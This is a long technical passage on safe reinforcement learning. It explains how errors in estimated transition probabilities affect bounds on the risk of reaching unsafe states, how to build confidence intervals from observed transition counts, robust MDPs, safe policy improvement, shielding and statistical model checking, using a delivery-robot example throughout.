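Tying parameters can hide a mistaken assumption that they are equal. Suppose an engineer assumes that two roads have the same crash probability, when it is really 0.01 on one and 0.05 on the other. With 9,000 trips on the first road and 1,000 on the second, the combined crash rate will be about 0.014, and a standard 95% interval will run from about 0.012 to 0.016, which excludes both true values. Because the roads share this interval, the engineer can't use it to detect that their probabilities differ. The engineer has to compare the roads before combining their data.

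## How errors in the transition model change the safety bound

Errors in an estimated model's transition probabilities can change the risk computed over a limited number of steps by at most the error in one step times the number of steps.

### The error in one step times the number of steps

Total variation distance is a common measure of the error in one step. It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another, which equals half the L1 distance. The delivery robot's estimated probabilities are 0.01 for crashing, 0.19 for finishing and 0.80 for driving on. The worst case within their intervals is 0.02, 0.15 and 0.83. Turning the first distribution into the second moves 0.04 from finishing, with 0.01 going to crashing and 0.03 to driving on, so the distance is 0.04.

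Suppose that every estimated distribution is within total variation distance ε of the true one. Imagine two robots that start in the same state and follow the same policy, one in the estimated model and one in the true model. As long as their histories agree, they take the same action, and we can draw their next states jointly so that these differ with probability at most ε. The probability that the robots separate within H steps is therefore at most Hε. If they stay together, either both reach an unsafe state or neither does, so

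|true risk within H steps − estimated risk within H steps| ≤ Hε

The argument also works if the policy has memory, or if the true probabilities change from step to step but stay within ε of the estimates.

The two robots stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ, which gives the tighter bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. With ε = 0.04, this is 0.185 instead of 0.20 after five steps, and 0.64 instead of 1 after 25. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) derive the same quantity from the overlap between the two distributions and give an example that rules out any better bound based on ε alone. In a safety version of this example, the robot stays where it is forever in the estimated model, but in the true model it falls into a pit with probability ε at each step. The risk of falling within H steps is 0 in the estimated model and exactly 1 − (1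 − ε)ᴴ in the true model.

The delivery robot is far from this extreme. Its risk of crashing within five steps is 0.034 in the estimated model and 0.071 in the worst case, a difference of 0.037.

### The simulation lemma

Bounds of this kind go back to the "simulation lemma" in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). The paper's learning agent builds a model of its environment, and the lemma shows how accurate that model must be before the agent can rely on the returns it predicts. For N states, T steps and a largest possible return of G, the predicted return is within m of the true return if every transition probability and payoff has an error of at most about (m/(NTG))².

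The proof sets aside all transitions with a probability below some small β. A run of T steps uses one of these with probability at most βNT. For the other transitions, an absolute error of α is a relative error of at most α/β, which compounds over the T steps. Setting β to the square root of α keeps both the probability of using a set-aside transition and the compounded error small.

This requirement is much stricter than necessary. With 100 states, 100 steps, a largest return of 1 and a margin of 0.01, it limits errors to about 10⁻¹² per transition, ignoring a constant factor. Under the bound Hε, a total variation distance of 0.0001 is enough. Errors of 2 · 10⁻⁶ per transition achieve this even if every state has 100 possible next states. According to Lobel and Parr, the change from errors in single transitions to errors in whole distributions goes back to a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns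 and Langford.

Many versions of the lemma have the square of the horizon in place of H. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, gives a bound that grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon under a discount factor γ. In those versions, the agent can collect a reward at every step, so it can lose many later rewards after one wrong step. An unsafe outcome counts only once, which removes one factor of the horizon. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) also gives a linear bound when the total reward is at most 1.

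*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that improvements must come from how a model is trained, not from a tighter analysis of its errors. This is right if ε is all we know about the errors, but we can get a much better bound if we also know which transitions are wrong.

### An exact formula for the change in risk

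Fix a policy. Let x̂(s) and x(s) be the probabilities of ever reaching an unsafe state from s in the estimated model P̂ and the true model P. In every state where the run continues, each value is the average of its successors' values. Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting Σ P̂(s′ | s) · x(s′), gives

x(s) − x̂(s) = Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] · x(s′) + Σ P̂(s′ | s) · [x(s′) − x̂(s′)]

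Call the first sum c(s). It is the effect of using the wrong probabilities for one step. The second sum is the difference we started with, one step later in the estimated model. Applying the equation again to that difference, and then again, adds c(s) once for every visit to s. If runs in the estimated model end with probability 1, the result is

x(s₀) − x̂(s₀) = Σ v̂(s) · c(s)

where s₀ is the starting state and v̂(s) is the expected number of visits to s in the estimated model.

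The robot drives for five steps on average in the estimated model. In the worst-case model, the probability of crashing at each step is 0.01 higher and the probability of driving on is 0.03 higher. A crash has the value 1, and driving on has the worst-case value 0.1176. The total crash risk therefore rises by 5 · (0.01 + 0.03 · 0.1176), or about 0.068, from 0.05 to 0.118.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) contains this identity for rewards over a fixed number of steps. The identity also holds with the roles of the two models swapped. The robot drives for 5.88 steps on average in the worst-case model, and 5.88 · (0.01 + 0.03 · 0.05) is again 0.068.

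Either way, the formula needs a quantity from the true model, which the engineer doesn't have. But all values lie between 0 and 1, so c(s) is at most ε, and

true risk ≤ estimated risk + ε · (expected number of steps in the estimated model)

This bound needs no limit on the number of steps. For the robot, it gives 0.05 + 5 · 0.04 = 0.25, more than twice the correct 0.118. The bound is too high because it counts all the probability taken from finishing as going to crashing. Three quarters of that probability goes to driving on, after which the robot usually still finishes.

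Under the exact formula, some errors also have little or no effect on the risk. If the robot uses a side street once in every 100 deliveries, the expected number of visits per delivery is 0.01, and an error of 0.3 there changes the risk by at most 0.003. An error that moves probability between two equally risky next states has no effect.

A safety bound can use the model's average error over the states a policy visits, instead of its largest error over all states. The 2022 survey gives a version of the simulation lemma for a model trained on data from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Its bound has one term for the model's error and another for the difference between the two policies, because a model that is accurate on the states in its training data may be wrong on the states a new policy visits.

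### Derivatives and where to collect more data

When the errors are small, the true values are close to the estimated ones, so the formula needs only the estimated model. If the crash probability p changes by Δp and the finishing probability q by Δq, the robot's risk changes by about

5 · [Δp − 0.05 · (Δp + Δq)] = 4.75 · Δp − 0.25 · Δq

These factors are the derivatives of p/(p + q), which are q/(p + q)² and −p/(p + q)². An error in the crash probability matters 19 times as much as an equally large error in the finishing probability. For larger errors, the derivatives give only an approximation. The worst case they give is 0.1075, which is not a valid bound because the true worst case is 0.1176.

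The best place to collect data also depends on how uncertain each probability is. The crash probability could be 0.01 too low, which would add about 0.0475 to the risk. The finishing probability could be 0.04 too high, which would add about 0.01. Better data on crashes would therefore help more, although the finishing probability has the wider interval. The amount of existing data matters too, because 100 new records narrow an interval based on 50 records much more than one based on 5,000.

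In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) treat the number of samples for each unknown probability as a parameter. They take the derivative of the worst-case result with respect to that number to estimate how much one more sample would improve the result.

In one example, a vehicle delivers a package in an area with five types of terrain, each with its own unknown probability of slipping. The estimated model predicts a trip of 25.51 steps, while the true average is 21.62. The ordinary derivative is largest for the fourth terrain type, at 22.96, compared with 16.00 for the first. But the fourth type already has 60 samples and the first only 12. One more sample of the first type would lower the upper bound on the trip's length by about 2.74 steps, compared with 0.07 for the fourth. The derivative for the third type is zero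 because the vehicle's route never crosses it.

The method first solves a linear program to find the worst-case transition probabilities and identify which of their limits they reach. If a small change in the parameters leaves these probabilities at the same limits, the derivatives follow from a system of linear equations. The derivatives may not exist where several choices of probabilities give the same worst case, or where a small parameter change in one direction alters the worst case but a change in the other doesn't.

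A second linear program finds the parameters with the largest derivatives without computing every derivative. On a robust model with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, computing the worst case took 340 seconds. Finding the largest derivative took another 3.5 seconds, whereas computing every derivative would have taken about 160. With 80,000 states, the worst-case computation reached the one-hour limit.

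Badings and colleagues then used the derivatives to choose what to sample next, in a grid world with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters. The upper bound approached the true value faster than when they sampled all parameters equally, sampled the parameter with the widest interval, or weighted the widths by expected visits. The experiment assumed that the engineer can sample any parameter at will. Each interval had its own 90% confidence level, so the bound does not hold with 90% confidence for the whole model. The method covers Markov chains but not MDPs.

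### The jump at zero

If runs can last forever, a tiny error in a transition probability can change the risk from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot circles in a depot and at each step falls into a pit with probability η. The robot never falls if η is 0, but it eventually falls with probability 1 even if η is only one in a million. Solan's *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (2000) uses a two-state example of this kind. The bound based on the expected number of steps gives no useful limit here, because the robot circles forever in the estimated model.

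Limiting the number of steps removes the jump. The probability of falling within H steps is 1 − (1 − η)ᴴ, which changes smoothly with η. For η = 0.001, it is about 0.095 within 100 steps and 0.63 within 1,000.

Jansen and colleagues' survey of parametric models notes that the probability of reaching a state is a lower semi-continuous function of the parameters, so at a jump it takes the lower value. The computed risk can therefore be far too low if a transition's estimated probability is exactly zero but its true probability is positive, and far too high if the true probability is zero but the estimate is even slightly positive. The function has no jumps in chains without loops.

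### Known supports and relative errors

Solan proved that the jump disappears if the estimated and true models have the same support. The computed value then approaches the true value as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones, even in two-player games. An engineer who knows which transitions are possible can therefore make the error in the risk as small as needed by collecting enough data.

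The theorem gives no limit on how large the errors in the probabilities can be. Solan's working paper also states that if every probability changes by less than a certain percentage, the result changes by less than that percentage too, but the robot is a counterexample. Raising its crash probability by 10% and lowering its finishing probability by 10% raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.060, a 21% increase.

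*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) gives a bound that accounts for this compounding. It uses Freidlin and Wentzell's formula for the probability of ending in a particular state, which is a fraction. The numerator and denominator are sums of products of transition probabilities, without minus signs, and each product has one factor for every state in which the run continues. For the robot, the fraction is p/(p + q).

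Suppose there are n such states and every probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + r in either direction. The numerator and denominator then each change by a factor of at most (1 + r)ⁿ, so the risk changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)²ⁿ. In the robot's worst case, the crash probability doubles, so r is 1 and the bound is 0.05 · 2² = 0.20. This is tighter than 0.25 but well above 0.118.

Chatterjee's theorem limits the absolute change in the safety probability to (1 + r)²ᴺ − 1, where r is the relative error in the transition probabilities and N is the total number of states. It also covers MDPs, games and requirements about infinite runs. Dividing an absolute error by the smallest positive transition probability gives a value for r. Because r is relative, rare transitions take more observations to estimate. Estimating a probability of 0.01 to within 10% of its value takes about 38,000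 observations at 95% confidence, while a probability of 0.0001 takes about 3.8 million.

### How the horizon affects the amount of data

Longer runs require more data, but how much more depends on the analysis. In Kearns and Singh's version of the simulation lemma, the required number of visits to each state grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, H. With the bound Hε, it grows with the square of H, because ε must shrink in proportion to 1/H to keep the bound fixed, and halving the width of a standard confidence interval takes four times as much data.

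The error bound can overstate how much data is needed. Suppose deliveries take 100 steps on average and 5% of them end in a crash. To get the risk to within 0.01, the bound requires ε = 0.0001. A standard confidence interval that ignores how rarely deliveries end needs about 180 million recorded steps to estimate a single probability this precisely. But the model's estimate of the risk is the share of recorded deliveries that ended in a crash, and estimating this share to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 1,800 deliveries, or 180,000 steps. If deliveries were twice as long, the same number of deliveries would be enough, so the number of steps would double rather than quadruple as the bound implies.

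Azar and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2013. It assumes what Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, describes as a simulator oracle, which returns a random next state for any state and action on request. For values between 0 and 1, estimating the best achievable value to within m takes a number of samples proportional to

(number of states) · (number of actions) / ((1 − γ) · m²)

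apart from a logarithmic factor. Here 1/(1 − γ) is the average length of a run that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the requirement grows linearly with the horizon. They also proved a matching lower bound, which means that no method can do substantially better on all models. Early proofs of the upper bound applied only to large samples, and later work removed this restriction.

The horizon matters even less when one counts whole runs instead of single steps. The 2020 paper on long horizons showed that the number of runs needs to grow only logarithmically with H if the total reward is at most 1. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed this dependence on H for a fixed number of states and actions. These results describe how the need for data grows, but their constants are usually too large or too vague for computing a safety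 bound from a particular data set.

### Adding a margin or solving the robust MDP

If the engineer has an interval for every transition, solving the robust MDP usually gives a much tighter bound than adding a margin to the estimated risk. Some distributions within the robot's intervals are 0.07 away from the estimate, so a margin that covers all of them gives 0.05 + 5 · 0.07 = 0.40. This equals the earlier worst case for an L1 ball around the intervals, so the margin is loose because it replaces the intervals with a single distance, not because it multiplies by five steps.

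A margin can also lead to the wrong policy. In the robot's slow mode, the estimated risk is 0.029, deliveries take 9.7 steps on average, and the worst-case distribution is 0.02 from the estimate. Adding the margin gives a bound of 0.22. The normal mode's bound is 0.25 if its margin also uses the distance to its worst case. The slow mode therefore looks safer, but its actual worst-case risk is 0.20, compared with 0.118 for the normal mode.

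With many states, a margin may give no information. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a row of 21 positions, with a pit at one end and an exit at the other. In the estimated model, it moves one position either way with probability 0.5, so its risk of reaching the pit is 0.5 and it takes 100 steps on average. If the true probability of moving towards the pit can be as high as 0.51, the margin is 100 · 0.01 = 1, and the bound is useless. Robust value iteration gives a risk of 0.60. The margin is much larger than the actual increase because it adds 0.01 per step, while the exact formula adds only about 0.001, since the risks at the two positions next to the robot differ by only about 0.1.

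A margin is more useful before any data have been collected, when the engineer needs a rough idea of how accurate the model must be. It also works when the model is too large to solve but can be simulated, as with many neural models, if someone can justify a value for ε.

The error bound Hε also covers every policy at once, including one chosen because it looked best in the estimated model. That policy's true risk within H steps is at most its estimated risk plus Hε, even though, as described earlier, optimisation tends to favour policies whose risk is underestimated. As in Lobel and Parr's argument for rewards, its true risk is also at most 2Hε above the lowest achievable risk. The 2Hε allows for an error of up to Hε in the estimated risk of each of two policies, the chosen one and the truly safest one.

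## Building confidence sets from observed transitions

Adding a margin and solving a robust MDP both require a limit on the model's error. So far, we have assumed that the engineer already has such limits, for example a crash probability between 0.005 and 0.02. They can be computed from transition counts, but the resulting intervals are sometimes wrong. The confidence level of the final bound depends on the chance that at least one interval in the model misses its true probability.

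### From counts to a safety bound

Suppose the engineer decides in advance to record 1,000 driving steps of the delivery robot. It crashes in 10 of them, finishes in 190 and drives on in 800. The engineer wants a 95% confidence bound on the risk of ever crashing, so δ is 0.05.

1. Divide each count by 1,000, which gives the estimates 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80.
2. Divide δ by the number of unknown transitions, which gives each a share δ′ of 0.05/3, or about 0.017.
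3. For each transition, compute an interval that misses the true probability with probability at most δ′.
4. Solve the resulting interval MDP with robust value iteration.

Schnitzer and colleagues describe this as a standard technique. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides δ only among transitions whose outcome is uncertain, because a transition with probability 1 needs no estimate. The table shows the robot's intervals under two formulas.

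| Next state | Count | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10 | 0 to 0.059 | 0.004 to 0.020 |
| Finish | 190 | 0.141 to 0.239 | 0.161 to 0.221 |
| Drive on | 800 | 0.751 to 0.849 | 0.768 to 0.829 |

The estimated risk is 0.05. The same 1,000 steps give a bound λ of about 0.29 with the Hoeffding intervals and 0.112 with the Clopper–Pearson intervals.

### Why the bound inherits the confidence level

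Suppose the model has m intervals and each misses with probability at most δ/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is known as the union bound. Therefore

Pr[at least one interval misses] ≤ m · δ/m = δ

The uncertainty set therefore contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the true risk is no higher than the worst case over the set, so λ is valid with at least the same probability.

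The union bound doesn't require the intervals to be independent. If the set contains the true model, the worst-case risk over the set is an upper bound on the true risk of every policy, including one chosen because it looked good on the same data. The engineer can also bound the risk of several kinds of unsafe outcome, and all the bounds hold together with confidence 1 − δ. However, the number of records must not depend on what they show, so an engineer who keeps recording until the bound looks good needs wider intervals.

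### Three formulas

Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

p̂ ± √( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) )

where n is the number of records for the state and action, and p̂ is the observed frequency. The width depends on n but not on p̂, so an event seen in 1% of the records gets as wide an interval as one seen in half of them, apart from cutting the ends off at 0 and 1.

For a half-width of 0.01 with δ = 0.05 split over three transitions, the formula requires ln(120)/0.0002, or about 23,900 records.

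The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. If the event occurred k times, the lower end ℓ and the upper end u solve

Pr[at least k occurrences in n trials, if the probability is ℓ] = δ′/2

Pr[at most k occurrences in n trials, if the probability is u] = δ′/2

with ℓ = 0 if k = 0 and u = 1 if k = n. Statistical software finds both ends as quantiles of beta distributions: the δ′/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the 1 − δ′/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

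This interval is widest when the event occurs in half the trials, and about 14,400 records are then needed to reduce its total width to 0.02. If the event occurs in 1% of trials, about 700 records are enough.

The difference is largest when the event has never occurred. Suppose there are no crashes in 1,000 trials and the engineer wants only a 95% upper confidence limit. The Clopper–Pearson limit solves (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives u = 0.003. This is the same calculation as for the protection system that survived 4,602 demands. Hoeffding's one-sided limit is √(ln(20)/2000), or 0.039, and lowering it to 0.003 would take about 166,000 trials without a crash.

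Weissman's bound gives an L1 ball around the whole estimated distribution. For r possible next states and a share δ″ of the error for this state and action, the radius is

d = √( 2 · [ln(2ʳ − 2) + ln(1/δ″)] / n )

With two next states, the ball allows exactly the same distributions as Hoeffding's interval for the probability of one of them. With the robot's three next states, d is 0.098, so nature can move 0.049 of probability from finishing to crashing, which again gives a bound of 0.29.

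With more next states, the ball is better if the risk varies across many of them, and Hoeffding's intervals are better if only one is dangerous. For ten next states and δ″ = 0.05, nature can raise a single probability 1.29 times as far within the ball as within the intervals. But the intervals may let it raise five probabilities and lower the other five, moving almost four times as much probability in total as the ball allows.

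In *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) reach a similar conclusion for L1 and L∞ sets. They also adjust the shape of the set by weighting each next state based on estimated values. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem, they used 100 samples per state and action. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed return was 490 with either unweighted Hoeffding set, 655 with the weighted L1 set and 7,156 with the weighted L∞ set. Their error bounds treat the weights as fixed, so an engineer relying on these bounds should compute the weights from separate data.

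### Intervals that miss too often

Many textbook intervals are narrower because they don't always reach their stated confidence. The most familiar is the Wald interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error. If the record contains no crash, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the point 0. In the earlier example with 100 recorded steps, this happens 37% of the time, so a "95%" interval misses the true probability at least that often.

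*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) found that many simulation tools use unsound methods such as this one. Several other common intervals reach their stated confidence only on average over all possible true probabilities. A safety bound must reach its stated confidence for the actual probability, which may be one where these intervals fall short.

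Some interval methods for MDPs are not designed to provide a confidence level. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a point estimate, Hoeffding intervals and "linearly updated" intervals, which blend earlier bounds with new data. All three converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but only the Hoeffding intervals give a guarantee from a finite data set.

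### Getting more from the same data

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared Hoeffding's interval with the Clopper–Pearson interval and a version of the Wilson score interval corrected for small samples, to see how much data better statistics could save. The Wilson interval contains the probabilities within a set number of standard deviations of the observed frequency. Both alternatives needed less data than Hoeffding's interval. Wilson was slightly better for frequencies near one half and Clopper–Pearson for frequencies near 0 or 1.

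Budde and colleagues list the corrected Wilson interval as unsound, although some work treats it as valid for every true probability. Its coverage can fall below the stated level when the required confidence is high and the probability is close to 0 or 1. Crash probabilities are usually in that range, where the Clopper–Pearson interval is both safer and narrower.

Meggendorfer and colleagues also proved that an interval introduced by Badings, Romao and colleagues in 2023 is the Clopper–Pearson interval with δ′/n in place of δ′. For 1,000 trials without a crash and δ′ = 0.05, this substitution raises the upper limit on the crash probability from 0.0037 to 0.0105.

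Their other improvements use the structure of the model to spend less of δ:

- If an action has only two possible next states, one interval is enough, because the other probability is one minus the first.
- Estimates for different state-action pairs are independent, so each of m pairs can have an error of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m) instead of δ/m. The gain is tiny. For δ = 0.05 and 100 pairs, the share rises from 0.0005 to 0.000513.
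- Some probabilities don't affect the answer, such as those in states from which the agent can avoid unsafe states with certainty.
- A program can replace a group of states by a single step from its entrance to its exits, and estimate only the probabilities of the exits.

The last idea works well for the delivery robot. Its 1,000 driving steps contain 200 completed trips, of which 10 ended in a crash. The engineer can estimate one crash probability per trip instead of three probabilities per step, and assign all of δ to that one estimate. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 10 crashes in 200 trips is 0.090, compared with 0.112 from the separate intervals. But if an agent can choose among several actions inside the group, each combination of choices needs its own estimate, so merging can also give a worse bound.

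The experiments used eight models from PRISM's benchmark suite and a Mars rover model, with δ = 0.1. The baseline was Hoeffding's interval with δ divided equally among all transitions. The first experiment measured how many samples were needed to learn every transition probability to a given precision. Switching to Wilson or Clopper–Pearson reduced the number of samples by a factor of about 1.3 on average, and adding the general structural improvements raised the average factor to 1.75. Leaving out transitions that didn't matter for a particular question raised it to 91, with a range of 1.6 to 1,579.

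The second experiment compared the methods on the final result, an interval for the probability of reaching a goal. The baseline computed this interval from a fixed set of simulated runs. The improved method then used only as many of those runs as it needed to get an interval at least as narrow.

| Benchmark | Width of final interval | Runs, baseline | Runs, improved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
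| Mars rover | 0.556 | 77,400 | 41,662 | 2 |
| FireWire, with deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 |
| Consensus protocol | 0.338 | 5,520 | 754 | 7 |
| Wireless network, with deadline | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 |
| Wireless network, collisions | 0.724 | 79,680 | 5,859 | 14 |
| CSMA network protocol | 0.111 | 9,240 | 637 | 15 |
| Pac-Man, crash | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 | 16 |
| Zeroconf address selection | 0.066 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 |
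| Zeroconf, with deadline | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 |

The improved method can therefore reduce the number of runs by up to two orders of magnitude, but the reduction depends heavily on the model. Some of the intervals are also too wide to be of much use. For the wireless network with a deadline, the earlier method gave an interval of width 0.914 after 2.5 million runs, and the improved method reached the same width with fewer runs.

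### When the data are a fixed log

Often the engineer can't choose which actions to record and has only a log of past operation. If an action never occurs in the log, Schnitzer and colleagues give each of its transitions the interval from 0 to 1. If one of the possible next states is unsafe, the probability of reaching it could then be 1, so the worst-case risk of the action is 1. Robust value iteration avoids such actions where it can. If the previous driver never used the side street, the new policy won't use it either, even if it is the safest route.

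Having no data on a state matters less if the robot rarely reaches it. Suppose a road closure at a junction would force the robot onto a detour that nobody has recorded. If no closure occurred in 1,000 visits to the junction, the probability of a closure on each visit is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence. Even if every detour ended in a crash, detours would then add at most 0.003 to the risk of each visit.

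For these intervals, the engineer doesn't need to know how the previous driver chose actions, as long as the recorded state contains everything that affects both the driver's choice and the outcome. Suppose the side street has a crash probability of 0.01 in dry weather and 0.10 in wet weather, and half of all days are wet. The driver used it only on dry days, but the log doesn't include the weather. With 100 crashes in 10,000 trips, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.012. A new policy that always takes the side street would have a crash probability of 0.055, but more data from the same driver would only narrow the interval around 0.01.

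The formulas also assume that all records for a state and action are independent draws from one distribution. If the system drifts over time, the interval can be much too narrow, as in the earlier example of a probability that rose from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through the recording. The engineer has to check separately whether the log still matches the system, for example by comparing early records with late ones.

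### Improving on a baseline

Safe policy improvement is a different way to use a fixed log. It starts from the baseline policy that collected the data and looks for a new policy π that, with high probability, is not much worse:

Pr[performance of π ≥ performance of the baseline − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is a permitted loss, and performance is usually discounted reward. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced SPIBB, an algorithm that copies the baseline's probability for any action with too few records in a state and otherwise favours the action that looks best in the estimated model. In areas such as pharmaceutical tests and crop management, people often collect the data without following a written policy. For these cases, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline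 Policy*, estimate the baseline from the recorded data and prove that a guarantee relative to the true baseline still holds.

The theory requires a lot of data, partly because it uses L1 balls. With 1,000 possible next states, a radius of 0.1 at δ″ = 0.05 requires about 139,000 records for each state and action, compared with 960 with three. *More for Less* (2023) reduces this requirement by rewriting the model so that every action has only two next states.

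"Safe" here is relative to the baseline, so a new policy that crashes on 20% of its trips counts as safe if the baseline does too. To get an absolute bound, the engineer must bound the baseline's risk separately. Suppose the log contains 1,000 complete trips with 30 crashes. The baseline's crash probability is then at most 0.043 with 97.5% confidence. If policy improvement also guarantees, with 97.5% confidence, that the new policy's crash probability is at most 0.01 higher, then by the union bound the new policy's crash probability is at most λ = 0.053 with 95% confidence.

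*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a safety requirement by building an interval MDP from the same log, using Hoeffding's inequality and assuming that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. A "shield" then blocks every action whose worst-case risk is above a threshold θ even if the safest possible behaviour follows it. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average performance of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, for every size of data set.

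But θ does not limit the total risk of a shielded policy, because the shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken. Suppose an action crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the robot to the same place, where a completely safe action is also available. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the risky action every time. A policy that takes it three times crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. To get a valid λ for the finished policy, the engineer still has to compute that policy's worst case in the interval MDP.

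### Why the guaranteed range is so much wider than the error

The Hoeffding interval for the robot's crash probability has a half-width of 0.049, while the standard error of the estimate is only 0.003. The division of δ allows the interval to miss the true probability 1.7% of the time, but if that probability is 0.01, it misses less than once in 10²⁵ data sets. Most of the excess width comes from Hoeffding's formula, which must also hold when the probability is one half, and using a Clopper–Pearson interval instead removes most of the excess.

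Dividing δ among the transitions has a much smaller effect here. If each of the robot's intervals could use the full 0.05, the bound would fall from 0.112 to 0.099 with Clopper–Pearson, and from 0.29 to 0.26 with Hoeffding. The effect grows slowly with the number of transitions because that number appears inside a logarithm in Hoeffding's formula. With 10,000 transitions, each interval is 1.9 times as wide as for a single transition, and keeping the original width takes 3.5 times as much data. With a million transitions, it takes 4.7 times as much.

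This conservatism comes from requiring every interval in the model to be correct at the same time, although λ often remains valid even when a few of them miss. The union bound itself adds little. If m independent intervals each miss with probability δ/m, then for δ = 0.05 and large m, the probability that at least one misses is about 4.9%, close to the 5% that the union bound gives.

Another part of the excess comes from combining the intervals. Suppose a road has 100 segments, each with a crash probability of 0.001, so the risk for a whole trip is 0.095. The engineer has 10,000 records for each segment, with exactly 10 crashes in each set. With a separate 95% upper limit for each segment, the worst case for the trip is 0.156, because it puts all 100 probabilities at their upper limits together. In reality, some estimates would be too high and others too low, so the errors would largely cancel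 out. The guarantee also requires dividing δ among the 100 limits, which raises the bound to 0.223. Slightly more than half of the excess over 0.095 therefore comes from dividing δ, and the rest comes from assuming the worst for every segment at once.

Bounding the total avoids both problems. Given the 1,000 crashes across all segments, the engineer can be 95% confident that the 100 crash probabilities sum to at most about 0.105, and the risk of a trip can't exceed that sum. This works because the robot has to drive along every segment. If it could choose among many routes, the engineer would need a separate total for each route and would have to divide δ among them. For general models, Kueffner and colleagues build one confidence set for all the next states of an action, so they have to divide δ only among state-action pairs. This solves only part of the problem, because the analysis must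 still allow for the worst distribution in every pair at once.

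## Sampling until the bound is tight enough

A fixed log may leave the bound on the unsafe-outcome probability too loose to be useful. An engineer with a simulator can collect more data and try again. Statistical model checking of MDPs automates this. In the usual version, a program starts every run in the initial state, chooses the actions itself, and repeats four steps:

1. Sample: simulate runs and count how often each transition occurs.
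2. Infer: turn the counts into an interval for each transition probability.
3. Solve: compute the lowest achievable risk in the best and worst cases that the intervals allow.
4. Stop if these two numbers differ by less than ε. Otherwise, return to step 1.

If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true lowest risk lies between the two numbers, and the upper one is a valid λ for the robust policy.

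### The first practical algorithm

A 2014 method gave PAC guarantees for the probability of ever reaching a state, but for an action with just two equally likely outcomes, it needed more than a billion steps before it could update its first estimate. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presented the first practical algorithm for obtaining such guarantees.

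The program builds a partial model from the states it has visited and uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute a lower bound on the probability of each observed transition. These bounds sum to less than one, and the program assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcome. Suppose a robot tries a manoeuvre five times, succeeding four times and crashing once. With an error tolerance of 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is 0.48, so the probability of success is at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32. The crash probability is therefore at most 0.68, which is a loose bound but required only five samples.

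After the first round, the program favours actions that could still be the best. For an agent that minimises risk, these are the actions with the smallest lower bound on risk. In one benchmark with 27,766 states, the program found the exact answer after visiting 7% of them.

Ashok and colleagues tested their program on 16 benchmarks, some of them games with a second player. Given the number of next states for each action, the program brought the gap between the bounds below 0.1 on 14 benchmarks within six minutes. Given only a lower limit on the non-zero probabilities, it did so on six benchmarks in 30 minutes, and on five others the gap stayed at 1. Kueffner and colleagues later found that the original code did not divide δ properly, so some of the published gaps may be too small.

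### What the engineer must know about the support

In the earlier example of a robot circling in a depot, the risk of ever falling into the pit is 0 if η, the probability of falling at each step, is zero, but 1 if η is even slightly positive. If the robot doesn't fall in 1,000 steps, the engineer can be 95% confident that η is at most 0.003, and therefore that the risk of falling within the next 100 steps is at most 0.26. But no finite number of safe steps can show that η is exactly zero, so the engineer can't use the data to show that the risk of ever falling is below 1.

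The engineer therefore needs some other information. Knowing the support is enough, because it settles whether a fall is possible. A lower limit p_min on all non-zero transition probabilities also works. If a transition has a probability of at least p_min, the probability of missing it in n samples is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For p_min = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

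so 299 samples without a fall rule out the transition to the pit.

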